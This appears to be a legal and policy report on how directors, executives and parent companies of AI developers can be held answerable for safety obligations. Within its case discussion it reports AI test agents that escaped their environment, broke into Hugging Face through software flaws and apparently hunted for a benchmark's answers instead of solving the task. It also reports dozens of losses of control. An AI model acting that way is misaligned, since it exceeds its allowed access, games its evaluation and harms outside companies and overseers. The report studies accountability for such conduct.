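# Making the directors, executives and affiliates of AI developers answerable for safety obligations

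## Why does an obligation on the company not bind the people who run it?

The safety promises and laws that cover the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems mostly bind the companies that build them. An external safety obligation is a duty to limit the dangers of an AI system that a developer owes to someone outside it, such as a government, a contract partner or the public. Directors, executives, controlling shareholders and any parent company make the choices that keep or break such a duty. Each of them is a decision-maker, meaning a person or company with the power to start, stop or release AI work. The usual starting point in the United States is that the company, not the people who run it, answers for a broken obligation. An outsider who wants a decision-maker to answer for one has to work through company law, contracts, criminal law or executive pay.

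*Corporate Governance 2026* (Fontenot, Broder and colleagues, 2026) gives the practising lawyer's view that officers and directors are not normally liable for their company's violations unless they took a direct part in the wrongdoing or completely neglected their duty to supervise. California's frontier AI law follows this pattern by placing its reporting duties on developers, and developers' own documents follow it too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for the Californian law and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for the European code. It names no individual in either role, although the directors of the Irish company oversee risk as a board. In an opinion piece for Fortune, *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*,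 Tsetis (2026) calls for personal legal consequences for AI executives who knowingly put the public at risk. How much that would change depends a good deal on the word "knowingly", because company law already treats a knowing breach more harshly than a careless one.

### One risky test, and who can stop it

In an invented group of companies, the example group, a parent company with $55 billion in net assets (what it owns less what it owes) owns all the shares of a developer with $5 billion. The chief executive, who runs the developer, has $400 million in group shares.

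The developer has just trained a new model, and its researchers want to know whether it can break into protected computer networks. A realistic test gives the model tools and a target, and the model may escape the test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose a law forbids such a test until an independent expert has checked the containment. The check takes six weeks, and a competitor is about to release its own model.

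The head of research can stop the test by not scheduling it. This is the easiest level of the company at which to stop anything, but also the weakest, since the chief executive can overrule the refusal or appoint someone more willing. A refusal by the chief executive is more effective, because nobody higher up will usually hear of the question unless the chief executive raises it.

A safety committee can be made up of managers or of directors, and the two kinds have different powers. A committee of managers gives advice, and can veto a decision only if the chief executive or the board gives it that power. A board can give a committee of directors nearly all of its own powers under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the law under which American startups typically incorporate. OpenAI has both kinds of committee. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an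 internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result. Under that design, the advisory group cannot stop a test that the leadership wants. The design may be changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new framework was on the way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. The review's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, but that wording does not require the company to consult it.

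Committees also make it harder to tell who made a decision. At G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, the four members of the Frontier AI Governance Board can approve a release together without any one of them being responsible for the approval. The members are the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives G42 90% for having a risk committee at management level and 75% for its rules on when to go ahead, but 0% for naming an owner for each key risk.

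The board of directors can forbid the test, since the business runs under its direction, but directors know only what reaches them. The Delaware Code fully protects a director who relies in good faith on what officers, employees or carefully chosen experts report. If the chief executive reports that the containment is sound and nothing in the report looks odd, the directors who approve the test have probably done nothing wrong.

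Shareholders with a majority of the votes have power over the board because they can normally remove directors without giving a reason. The Delaware Code's rules on conflicts of interest also treat someone with as little as a third of the votes as a controlling stockholder, if those votes and a role in running the business together give that person the same power as a majority holder. In the example group, the parent is the developer's controlling shareholder, and it can also put pressure on the developer without a vote by withholding chips and cash. One person, often a founder, may in turn control the parent.

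In most companies, many people can say no, but someone more senior can overrule them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) presents the rocket launch as a better model, in which controllers poll every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the launch.

### Where the fine goes

Suppose nobody stops the test. The model escapes and breaks into other companies' systems, and a regulator fines the developer $1 billion for starting the test before the expert had finished.

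The developer pays the fine because the law treats a company as a person separate from the people who run it, a principle called separate legal personality. The company owns its property, signs its contracts and owes its debts. Because the chief executive ordered the test on the developer's behalf, the developer owes the fine.

Limited liability then protects the owners, who lose at most what they invested when the company cannot pay. Under the Delaware Code, shareholders do not owe the company's debts unless their own conduct makes them liable. The parent can lose the $5 billion in the developer, but creditors cannot reach the parent's own $55 billion unless the parent itself did something wrong or a court pierces the veil, which means making owners pay because they abused the company's separate existence. The same provision lets a company write into its charter that shareholders will pay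 its debts, to a stated extent and on stated conditions. This option deserves more attention in AI than it gets, since a developer's owners could use it to give up part of their limited liability.

Directors and officers do have their own fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty, but they owe it to the company they run, not to the regulator or the businesses whose systems the model damaged. If they breach it, the claim belongs to the developer, whose only shareholder is a parent that may have wanted the test. A limited liability company (LLC), a looser legal form than the corporation, can easily modify or eliminate its managers' fiduciary duties, as Weiss notes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*. The company that OpenAI makes responsible under Californian law is an LLC, though this does not show that it has changed or removed those duties.

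Weiss also points out that courts rarely second-guess directors' judgment. He means this to reassure boards that put safety first and fear lawsuits from profit-minded shareholders, but the same deference also protects boards that put speed first.

Exculpation removes most of what is left of the duty of care. It is a charter clause that frees directors or officers from paying damages, to the company or its shareholders, for careless decisions. Delaware first allowed it for directors in 1986, after a court had held a board liable in *Smith v. Van Gorkom*. According to H2O's *DGCL § 102(b)(7) Exculpation* (2024), a teaching text, most public companies adopted such clauses, and lawsuits shifted from carelessness to disloyalty. Vick's *Cooking Caremark?* dates the extension to officers to August 2022. The clause does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of law, and the company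 itself can still sue an officer. It would therefore not protect a chief executive who knew about the expert check and ran the risky test anyway, but it would probably protect a director who had read a lawyer's memo concluding that the rule did not apply.

Even when a director or officer incurs costs personally, the company can end up paying them. It can indemnify the person, which means paying their legal costs, settlements or penalties. When an outsider sues, the Delaware Code allows indemnification even for judgments and fines, provided that the person acted in good faith and reasonably believed the conduct was in, or at least not against, the company's interests. The company can also buy directors' and officers' insurance, which may cover liabilities that the company could not indemnify.

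If the developer pays $1 billion and the value of the group's shares falls by the same amount, the chief executive's holding shrinks by about $7 million, leaving some $393 million. Losing the entire developer would cost the chief executive about $35 million. Releasing the model six weeks early is worth $8 million to the chief executive if it lifts the share price by 2%. These are rough estimates. The share price can fall by far more than the fine after a scandal, and boards do dismiss people. Still, unless the company decides to sue its own chief executive, none of these rules makes the person who ordered the test pay any of the fine, and a director without shares may lose nothing at all.

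### Three routes to a decision-maker

The most direct way to bind the people who run a company is to have them owe the duty to the outsider personally. A statute can impose the duty on whoever holds the office of chief executive, the chief executive can sign a contract personally as well as for the company, and the law already holds people liable for wrongs they take part in themselves. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced in October 2026, aims at personal liability. It would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards on an AI agent whose hacking abilities they knew, or had reason to know, about. Murphy says that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or face prison. But according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for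 Hacking*, the bill places the duties on "operators" and "developers". Unless those words cover the people who run a developer, a prosecutor might still be able to charge only the company.

A duty can also reach directors through the company, as fiduciary duty does. The part of fiduciary duty that matters most for safety is the oversight duty, which requires directors to set up a system for monitoring central risks and to respond to its warnings. An external safety obligation can strengthen this route without mentioning directors' liability. California's law, as Fontenot and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to share whistle-blowers' disclosures with officers and directors every quarter. A director who has received a disclosure will find it harder to plead ignorance. The weak point of this route is that it depends on somebody who is entitled to sue on the company's behalf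 and wants to do so.

Another option is for the decision-maker to lose money, position or control, even without breaching a personal duty. A pay contract might cancel shares after a serious safety failure, or an outside trust might have the right to replace the directors. Cancelling a quarter of the chief executive's $400 million holding would cost them $100 million, about fourteen times what they lose when the fine lowers the share price. Much depends on who decides that the failure has happened. If the parent's board decides, the outsider is relying on people who may have approved the test.

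### Compensating, deterring and stopping

Outsiders may want to hold a decision-maker personally answerable to get compensation for victims, to deter a bad decision, or to stop the decision before it does harm.

Compensating victims, deterring executives and preventing harm can require different measures. If a chief executive is well insured, the businesses that the escaped model damaged can collect more money, but the threat of a lawsuit is less likely to stop the chief executive from ordering the test. A prison sentence may deter the next chief executive, but it pays the victims nothing. Neither measure stops a test that is about to start, which requires someone who knows about it beforehand and has the power to forbid it. A court can issue such an order without awarding damages. The Hawley–Murphy bill includes elements of all three approaches. Alongside civil and criminal liability, it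 would let federal and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers from hacking offences.

Rosenbacke and colleagues care most about the ability to stop a decision. In their view, someone has control only if they can step in while it can still change the outcome, which for an irreversible decision means beforehand. As far as they can see, no laboratory has yet described who outside the company can stop anything. Whoever had that authority would also need to understand what is going on in time to use it.

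Having to explain a decision is different from being penalized for it. A signed record of who approved a risky test forces the chief executive to give reasons, but it doesn't deter anyone if it can't lead to consequences. A penalty tied to the wrong measure can also backfire. A surgeon judged on death rates, for example, can keep the rate low by refusing very sick patients. Similarly, an AI developer might avoid dangerous tests altogether and release a model whose abilities nobody has measured. This is a reason to judge the quality of a decision as well as its outcome.

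### Why it matters whether the developer's assets come apart

Compensation requires assets that can be collected, and many threats deter a company only if it has something to lose. Asset separability is the degree to which outsiders can identify a developer's assets, separate them from the rest of its corporate group, value them, and seize or transfer them without destroying their worth or spreading danger.

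The example developer's $5 billion is probably in assets other than money. Much of it may consist of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights may run on the parent's chips, and the engineers who understand them may work for another affiliate (a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controller). If a court seized the weights, they would be hard to price, risky to auction, and of little use without the chips. Although the developer has its own balance sheet, its separability is very low.

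People who want victims to be paid tend to favor pooling the group's assets. A claim against the developer alone can recover at most $5 billion, while a claim against the whole group can also draw on the parent's $55 billion. Pooling also gives the parent a reason to monitor the developer. They may see ring-fencing, legal rules that keep one company's assets separate from those of its group, as a way to keep money from creditors.

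Weiss doubts that independent overseers can hold out against whoever controls the capital, computing power or know-how that a startup needs. That control brings informal power over the overseers, and even those who want only the public good may give way if the alternative is to watch the company fail. He argues from theory and from how startup finance works, so he shows that the pressure exists but not how often overseers yield to it. Suppose the example developer has a board of outsiders with no stake in the profits and full formal power to refuse the test. If they refuse and the parent cuts the supply of chips, the refusal threatens everything else the developer does. The board could refuse without that risk if the developer had its own chips, cash and staff.

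Making the overseers independent of the parent conflicts with letting victims reach the parent's money. If the developer has $5 billion in chips and cash of its own, along with the independent board, the overseers can refuse the parent's demands, but victims can recover no more than $5 billion. If the companies merge, victims can reach the parent's money, but the overseers again have to ask for next quarter's computing. A guarantee might ease the conflict, since a parent can promise to pay for harm done by a developer it does not run, but a parent that has to pay will usually want some control.

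## When can a safety commitment be enforced, and by whom?

An outsider can enforce a safety commitment only if the law gives them a right to act when the company breaks it. In the example group, the chief executive could promise the containment check in an interview, or the developer could include it in its published safety framework, an accord with the government, or a contract with a customer. A legislature could also require the check by statute, or a judge could order it. Even if the wording were the same each time, different people could respond if the developer skipped the check, and some of them could do very little.

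| Form of the commitment | Who can enforce it | Against whom | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nobody, as a promise; a public prosecutor or an injured customer, if it was misleading | The company, and sometimes the person who made the statement | An order to stop, penalties, repayment |
| Company framework | The company's own board and managers, unless a statute gives the framework legal force | Staff and managers | Discipline or dismissal |
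| Voluntary accord | Nobody | The companies that signed | Bad publicity |
| Contract | The other party | Whoever made the contract | Damages, sometimes an order to perform |
| Statute | Usually an attorney general, sometimes injured people | Whoever the statute covers, which in AI usually means the developer | Penalties and court orders, under some statutes prison |
| Court order | The party that won it | The defendants and, usually, officers who know of the order | Punishment for contempt of court |

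A company can be legally liable for a public statement even if nobody can enforce the statement as a promise. Suppose the developer announces that it will always wait for the expert, and a year later announces that it no longer will. It has probably not breached a duty to anyone, because nobody gave it anything in return for the promise. But if it tells customers that an expert checks every test while its researchers skip the check, it is making a false statement about its current practice, which consumer-protection law forbids. A promise can also be deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, though a prosecutor would find that hard to prove. A company that wants to abandon a safety pledge therefore faces the least legal risk if it drops the pledge openly before breaking it.

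### The record of the 2023 commitments

Seven AI companies made eight voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting unreleased model weights and reporting what models can and cannot do. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on how well they had kept these commitments.

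The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original wording. The commitment on model weights became three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a program for detecting insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. For each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they looked for evidence in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. A company earned the point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

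The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, took the top six places. Scores for protecting model weights averaged only 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to disclose how it guards its weights. Some signatories largely do not develop models, so the commitment on weights fitted them badly. A high score is also weak evidence that a company's safeguards work, because it rests on published descriptions of them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about a year and a half after the scoring period ended, although the models had changed by then, so the attack does not refute OpenAI's high score.

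The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and a company that broke one faced no penalty. Much of the wording was also too vague for a judge to apply. The companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", for example, and it is hard to imagine what would prove a breach of that. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, tailored to each kind of company and open to public verification, for instance through a report six months after signing. These changes would make a broken commitment easier to detect, but nobody would have a right to act on it unless the company's report turned out to be false.

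### When a statute enforces the company's own rules

California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. If the example developer put the containment check into its framework, skipping the check would break the law, even if no legislator had thought of such a check. The state's attorney general could then ask a court for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

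A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, so a rich group cannot avoid the law by moving its AI work into a subsidiary that has no revenue. But affiliates do not owe the penalty just because their revenue counted towards the threshold.

A $1 million penalty is very small for companies of this size. In the example group, it would lower the value of the chief executive's shares by about $7,000, while an early release might raise it by $8 million. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits probably deter more than the penalty does.

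SB 53 also leaves most of the framework's content to the developer, which can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that had promised to pause in certain circumstances could therefore lawfully withdraw the promise, provided it complied with the old version until it adopted the new one. This approach may reward vagueness, since a framework that commits a developer to little is easy to follow.

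New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, works similarly, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws penalize the developer and have no separate penalty for an executive who orders a breach.

### Who can enforce a founding mission?

A founding mission may be the broadest safety commitment a company makes, and it is among the hardest for an outsider to enforce. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit research laboratory in 2015 and left in 2018. He sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning the mission to develop AI for humanity's benefit and putting profit first, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI's Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed* (2025).

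Musk needed a legal right of his own to sue, since being a member of humanity was not enough. A contract would give him one. His *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) includes claims for breach of an express contract and of an implied contract, which a court infers from how people behaved. The defendants include Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman as individuals, and at least a dozen OpenAI companies and partnerships. Someone who makes a contract on a company's behalf does not usually become a party to it, so a contract claim against Altman depends on showing that he personally promised something.

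People who never dealt with the founders have to go through the attorney general, who polices charities on the public's behalf. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition for Attorney General Action*, 2025). They could not force him to act. Musk had already taken a more forceful approach by making Bonta a party to his lawsuit against OpenAI. Bonta asked the judge to dismiss him from the case, relying partly on the Eleventh Amendment, which protects states from most lawsuits in federal court (MLex, *California AG Bonta asks to be dismissed from Musk-OpenAI US lawsuit*, 2025). Later that year, he negotiated a memorandum with OpenAI instead.

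Very few people can claim a contract with an AI developer about its mission, and those who can may have other interests. Musk founded a competing developer, xAI, in 2023, and in 2025 he made an unsolicited $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's nonprofit arm. OpenAI countersued, accusing him of a years-long campaign of harassment, and in August 2025 the judge let that claim proceed towards a jury alongside his. Musk may still have been right about the mission, but a contract case depends on whether OpenAI made him a promise and broke it, which is a much narrower question than whether OpenAI is developing AI safely.

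### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave public officials something more concrete to sue over. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well agents find and exploit software flaws. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* summarizes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack. Hugging Face's investigators believe that an agent inferred that the company might host the benchmark's solutions and went looking for them instead of solving the task. The agent moved from OpenAI's test environment to an outside system, then entered Hugging Face through two flaws in the software that processes datasets. One flaw exposed passwords and other credentials, and the other let the agent run its own code. The investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions between July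 9 and 13.

Hundreds of agents took part, and the activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

Even so, the direct damage seems to have been small. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, and no other customer content. A lawsuit for damages might not recover much, but a public official who can sue over the danger itself has a stronger case.

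### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta's office demanded information from OpenAI at the end of September as part of an ongoing investigation (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, Bonta sued in San Francisco Superior Court on behalf of the people of California.

The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes the attack as entirely foreseeable. The state alleges that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws, after deliberately leaving out or removing the safeguards it puts on its public models. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had already escaped. The difference matters to the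 people who run the company because ignoring the signs means that somebody knew about them, and a court can ask who. If everyone missed them, the fault lies in OpenAI's monitoring and may be impossible to attribute to any one person.

The first of the state's two legal claims relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. According to the complaint, this was misleading because OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and kept experimenting despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If the court agrees, OpenAI will be liable for safety assurances that nobody had a contractual right to enforce. A drawback of this theory is that developers who publish nothing about their safety work give prosecutors less to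 call misleading.

The second claim is public nuisance, which is conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. It does not depend on anything OpenAI told the public. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains the state's argument that unsafe testing could do more harm to companies, public bodies and people online than it is worth to society. Bonta's office said when it announced the lawsuit, in the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Much of the state's argument depends on the testing being unsafe, because testing whether a model can break into networks has real value. The state will therefore have a stronger case if it can show that OpenAI could have run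 much the same tests with better containment.

Bonta could also learn things that academic researchers could not. Wang and colleagues had only the documents that companies chose to publish. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time he sued, according to International Business Times UK. Losing control of an agent does not necessarily mean a successful attack, but some of the incidents were serious. In one, agents gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*.

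Even a subpoena may not produce the information a state wants. California complains that OpenAI responded with mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI disputes that it hides its problems. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

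Pusateri also objected that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Other companies' failings are not normally a defense, but the objection has some merit as a policy argument, because a court order against OpenAI alone could slow its testing while its competitors carry on as before. No court had ruled on either claim when International Business Times UK reported the filing.

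### What the state could win

The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. The following totals are illustrations, not the state's own figures, and assume that both of the OpenAI entities the state has sued are liable for every violation. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the penalties come to $400,000. If each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's reconstruction is a violation, they come to $88 million. If each of a million misled users counts as a violation, they come to $5 billion, which is everything the example developer owns.

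The state also seeks to make OpenAI return money or property it acquired through unfair competition and give up the profits of its misconduct, a remedy called disgorgement. Disgorgement works better against a fraud that brought in money than against a reckless test. It may yield little here if nobody can determine what OpenAI earned by testing its models unsafely.

An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, would affect the next risky test most directly. The state wants one, along with an order to abate (end) the nuisance. According to the complaint, an agent escaped during a training run on September 20, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. A judge could order OpenAI to make such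 runs stop automatically, and if its managers disobeyed, the court could punish them for contempt. But the judge would have to write technical requirements for systems that OpenAI changes all the time, and somebody would have to check that the company complied.

### Other people who can sue

An attorney general has political reasons both to act and to hold back. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a finding that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. That money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, but a law that only the attorney general can enforce depends on that official being willing to sue companies that the state's budget relies on.

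Private plaintiffs can also use the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money or property through the practice, and they cannot collect the civil penalties. On September 29, a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack (Atkins 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). In November, four other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX at once, which partly answers OpenAI's complaint about being singled out.

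The four nonprofits want an injunction, and in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) they rely heavily on what the companies' leaders have said about the dangers of AI. They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25% chance that things will go very badly. The nonprofits use these warnings as evidence that the companies knew the risks, while Bonta uses OpenAI's reassurances as evidence that it misled people. But a warning about AI in general is fairly weak evidence that an executive knew a particular test was unsafe. The nonprofits have not sued any of the executives they quote.

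### Who the defendants are

California's complaint does not name an executive either. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC; its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation; and "Does 1-100". A Doe is a stand-in for a defendant the plaintiff cannot yet identify. California plaintiffs include them routinely, so the number does not mean that Bonta has 100 particular people in mind. But the Unfair Competition Law applies to individuals as well as companies. If documents from the case show that a particular executive saw the warning signs and ordered the tests to continue, the state could try to substitute that executive for a Doe. The Does could also turn out to include affiliates and contractors.

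In a lawsuit filed on June 1, 2026, mainly about the dangers of ChatGPT to its users, the Florida Attorney General's Office seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable for what it calls his "reckless and willful conduct" as OpenAI's founder and chief executive. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the legal grounds, which include deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida did not need a new AI statute to sue a chief executive, but winning against him is harder because the state must connect Altman's own conduct to the harm.

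The reasons for suing the OpenAI Foundation are less obvious. In the complaint's introduction, the California Department of Justice calls the Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC together "OpenAI" and does not describe a separate role for the Foundation in the Hugging Face test. Suing both lets the state seek penalties from each, and an injunction against the Foundation would bind the organization that controls the developer, so that neither could leave compliance to the other. The Foundation can still reply that a parent is not liable for its subsidiary's wrongs merely because it controls the subsidiary. The state would then have to show what the Foundation itself did, or give the court a reason to treat the two as one entity. The four nonprofits have also sued both OpenAI entities, but they have sued only Google LLC and not its parent, Alphabet.

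## How can a parent or sister company be made to answer?

The easiest way to make a parent answer for its subsidiary's safety obligations is to get the parent to agree beforehand. Suppose a government department will buy the example developer's models only if the developer waits for the independent expert before running a risky test. Because the group wants the sale, the department can also ask for a commitment from the parent, which has eleven times the developer's net assets.

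### What a parent can sign

The usual request is a parent guarantee, in which the parent promises to pay whatever the developer owes but fails to pay. The parent will probably insist on a cap. The guarantee covers only the developer's own debts, so if the developer owes nothing, the parent owes nothing under it.

The parent could also sign the contract as a party and take on the safety duty itself. The department could then ask a court to order the parent to stop a test, whereas a guarantee of payment only lets it collect money afterwards.

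Lawyers also have the parent promise to make every company it controls follow the rule. If one of them doesn't, the parent has broken its own promise. The promise can cover companies that do not exist yet, but it has to come from a company with the power to keep it. A developer cannot keep such a promise about its sister companies, because the parent controls them.

A successor clause is meant to bind whoever takes over the developer's business to the contract. When two companies merge, the surviving company takes on both companies' debts by law. A company that only buys assets generally does not take on the seller's debts unless it agrees to, or a court finds fraud, a disguised merger or a mere continuation of the old company. Two parties cannot bind a third party by contract, so a useful successor clause forbids the sale until the buyer has signed.

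Lenders often forbid borrowers to move valuable assets out of the lender's reach, and an outsider who cares about safety can ask an AI developer for the same commitment. The commitment needs careful wording to cover model weights, because a ban on "transferring" the model might not stop the developer from giving another company a copy and keeping the original.

### A clause that fails, and a better one

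The department's lawyer might write this:

> The Developer will not start a high-risk test until the Independent Expert has approved the containment in writing. If the Developer breaks this promise, it will pay the Department $200 million. The Parent will pay any part of that sum that the Developer does not pay. This agreement also binds the Developer's successors.

The parent then sets up a new subsidiary, gives it a copy of the weights and moves twenty engineers there. The next morning, the new company starts the test without the expert.

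The developer has not started a test, so it has not broken its promise. The parent guaranteed only the developer's debt, and there is no debt. The new company never signed anything, and it is probably not a successor, because the developer still exists and still sells its models. The department could argue that the group acted in bad faith, but courts are reluctant to give a party protection that it could have negotiated for itself.

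A better clause follows the model and puts the duty on the parent:

> The Parent will make sure that no company it controls starts a high-risk test on the Model, or on any copy or later version of it, before the Independent Expert has approved the containment in writing. The Parent will not let any other company have the Model or a copy until that company has signed this agreement. If the Parent breaks either promise, it will pay the Department $200 million.

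Now the parent is in breach as soon as the new company has the copy, which is before the test begins. The department still cannot sue the new company for breach of contract, but it can sue the parent for both money and a court order. The department would have to defend the $200 million figure as a reasonable estimate of the loss, because American courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum that works as a penalty.

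A group could still train a new model on the old one's answers, a technique called distillation, and argue that the result is neither a copy nor a later version. New York's RAISE bill, which the legislature passed in June 2025, addresses a similar gap by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). A contract could borrow that definition.

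The bigger limitation is bargaining power. A large customer may get a clause like this, but the businesses that an escaped model breaks into have usually had no chance to negotiate with the parent. They need a rule that binds the parent without its consent.

### Why courts rarely pierce the veil

The oldest such rule is veil piercing. The details vary by state, but a plaintiff usually has to show that the owner ran the company as an extension of itself and that treating the two as separate would lead to fraud or injustice. Courts look at whether the owner mixed the company's money with its own, ignored its board, gave it too little capital for its business or drained it of cash. In Delaware, the injustice has to come from misuse of the corporate form. An unpaid judgment alone is not enough, since nearly every creditor who asks a court to pierce the veil has one.

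Robert Thompson's *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (1991) examined about 1,600 American cases and found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40% of them, but never against the shareholders of a publicly traded company. John Matheson's *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups* (2009) looked only at parents and subsidiaries and found a rate of about 20%. Neither figure gives the odds for a new claim, because people drop weak cases and settle strong ones before a court decides. Still, courts seem unlikely to pierce the veil to reach a rich parent company that keeps proper records.

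The parent in the example group would probably be protected too. The developer has its own accounts and board, and $5 billion was not negligible capital for its business. Even if the escaped model did $20 billion of damage, the victims could not easily argue that the parent had abused the developer's separate existence, only that the developer had been too small for the danger it created.

Legislators sometimes protect owners further. Illinois General Assembly text on limited liability companies provides that a company's failure to observe the usual formalities is not a ground for making its members or managers personally liable. It also says that they may be liable for their own wrongful acts, even when they act on the company's behalf. A proposed Ohio Senate bill, *S. B. No. 146*, would shield owners from damages and civil penalties unless the claimant pierces the veil.

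### What the parent did itself

A parent can be liable for its own acts in the same way, without a court having to pierce the corporate veil. The leading American case is *United States v. Bestfoods*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1998. A subsidiary's chemical plant in Michigan had polluted the surrounding land, and the federal government wanted the parent to share the cleanup cost under a law that makes whoever operated a polluting facility liable.

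The Court held unanimously that a parent was not an operator merely because it controlled the subsidiary. The parent itself had to manage or direct the plant's operations connected with the pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules. General supervision of the subsidiary's budget and performance would not count.

The parent's liability therefore depends largely on whom a manager was working for. Corporate groups often put the same people on both boards, and the Court presumed that they act for the subsidiary when they make its decisions. It paid more attention to an environmental manager who worked only for the parent and had been conspicuously involved in dealing with the plant's toxic risks, and it sent the case back for a lower court to examine his role more closely.

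*Bestfoods* interprets an environmental statute, but its reasoning fits the risky AI test well. If the example parent's head of security, who has no job at the developer, orders the researchers to start without the expert, the parent is directly involved. If the order comes from the developer's chief executive, who also sits on the parent's board, a court may presume that it came from the developer alone. California's claim against the OpenAI Foundation raises the same question of who did what.

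The drawback is that a parent can reduce its own exposure by staying out of its subsidiary's safety decisions. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel used *Bestfoods* to measure the effect of reducing parents' liability. Before the 1998 ruling, courts in some regions had been readier to hold parents liable, so parents' protection increased most in those regions. Toxic emissions by the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in controlling pollution, not because they produced more. Chemical plants are very different from AI laboratories, and pollution is much easier to count than near misses in containment, but a parent that sets a developer's budget faces much the same choice about spending on safety.

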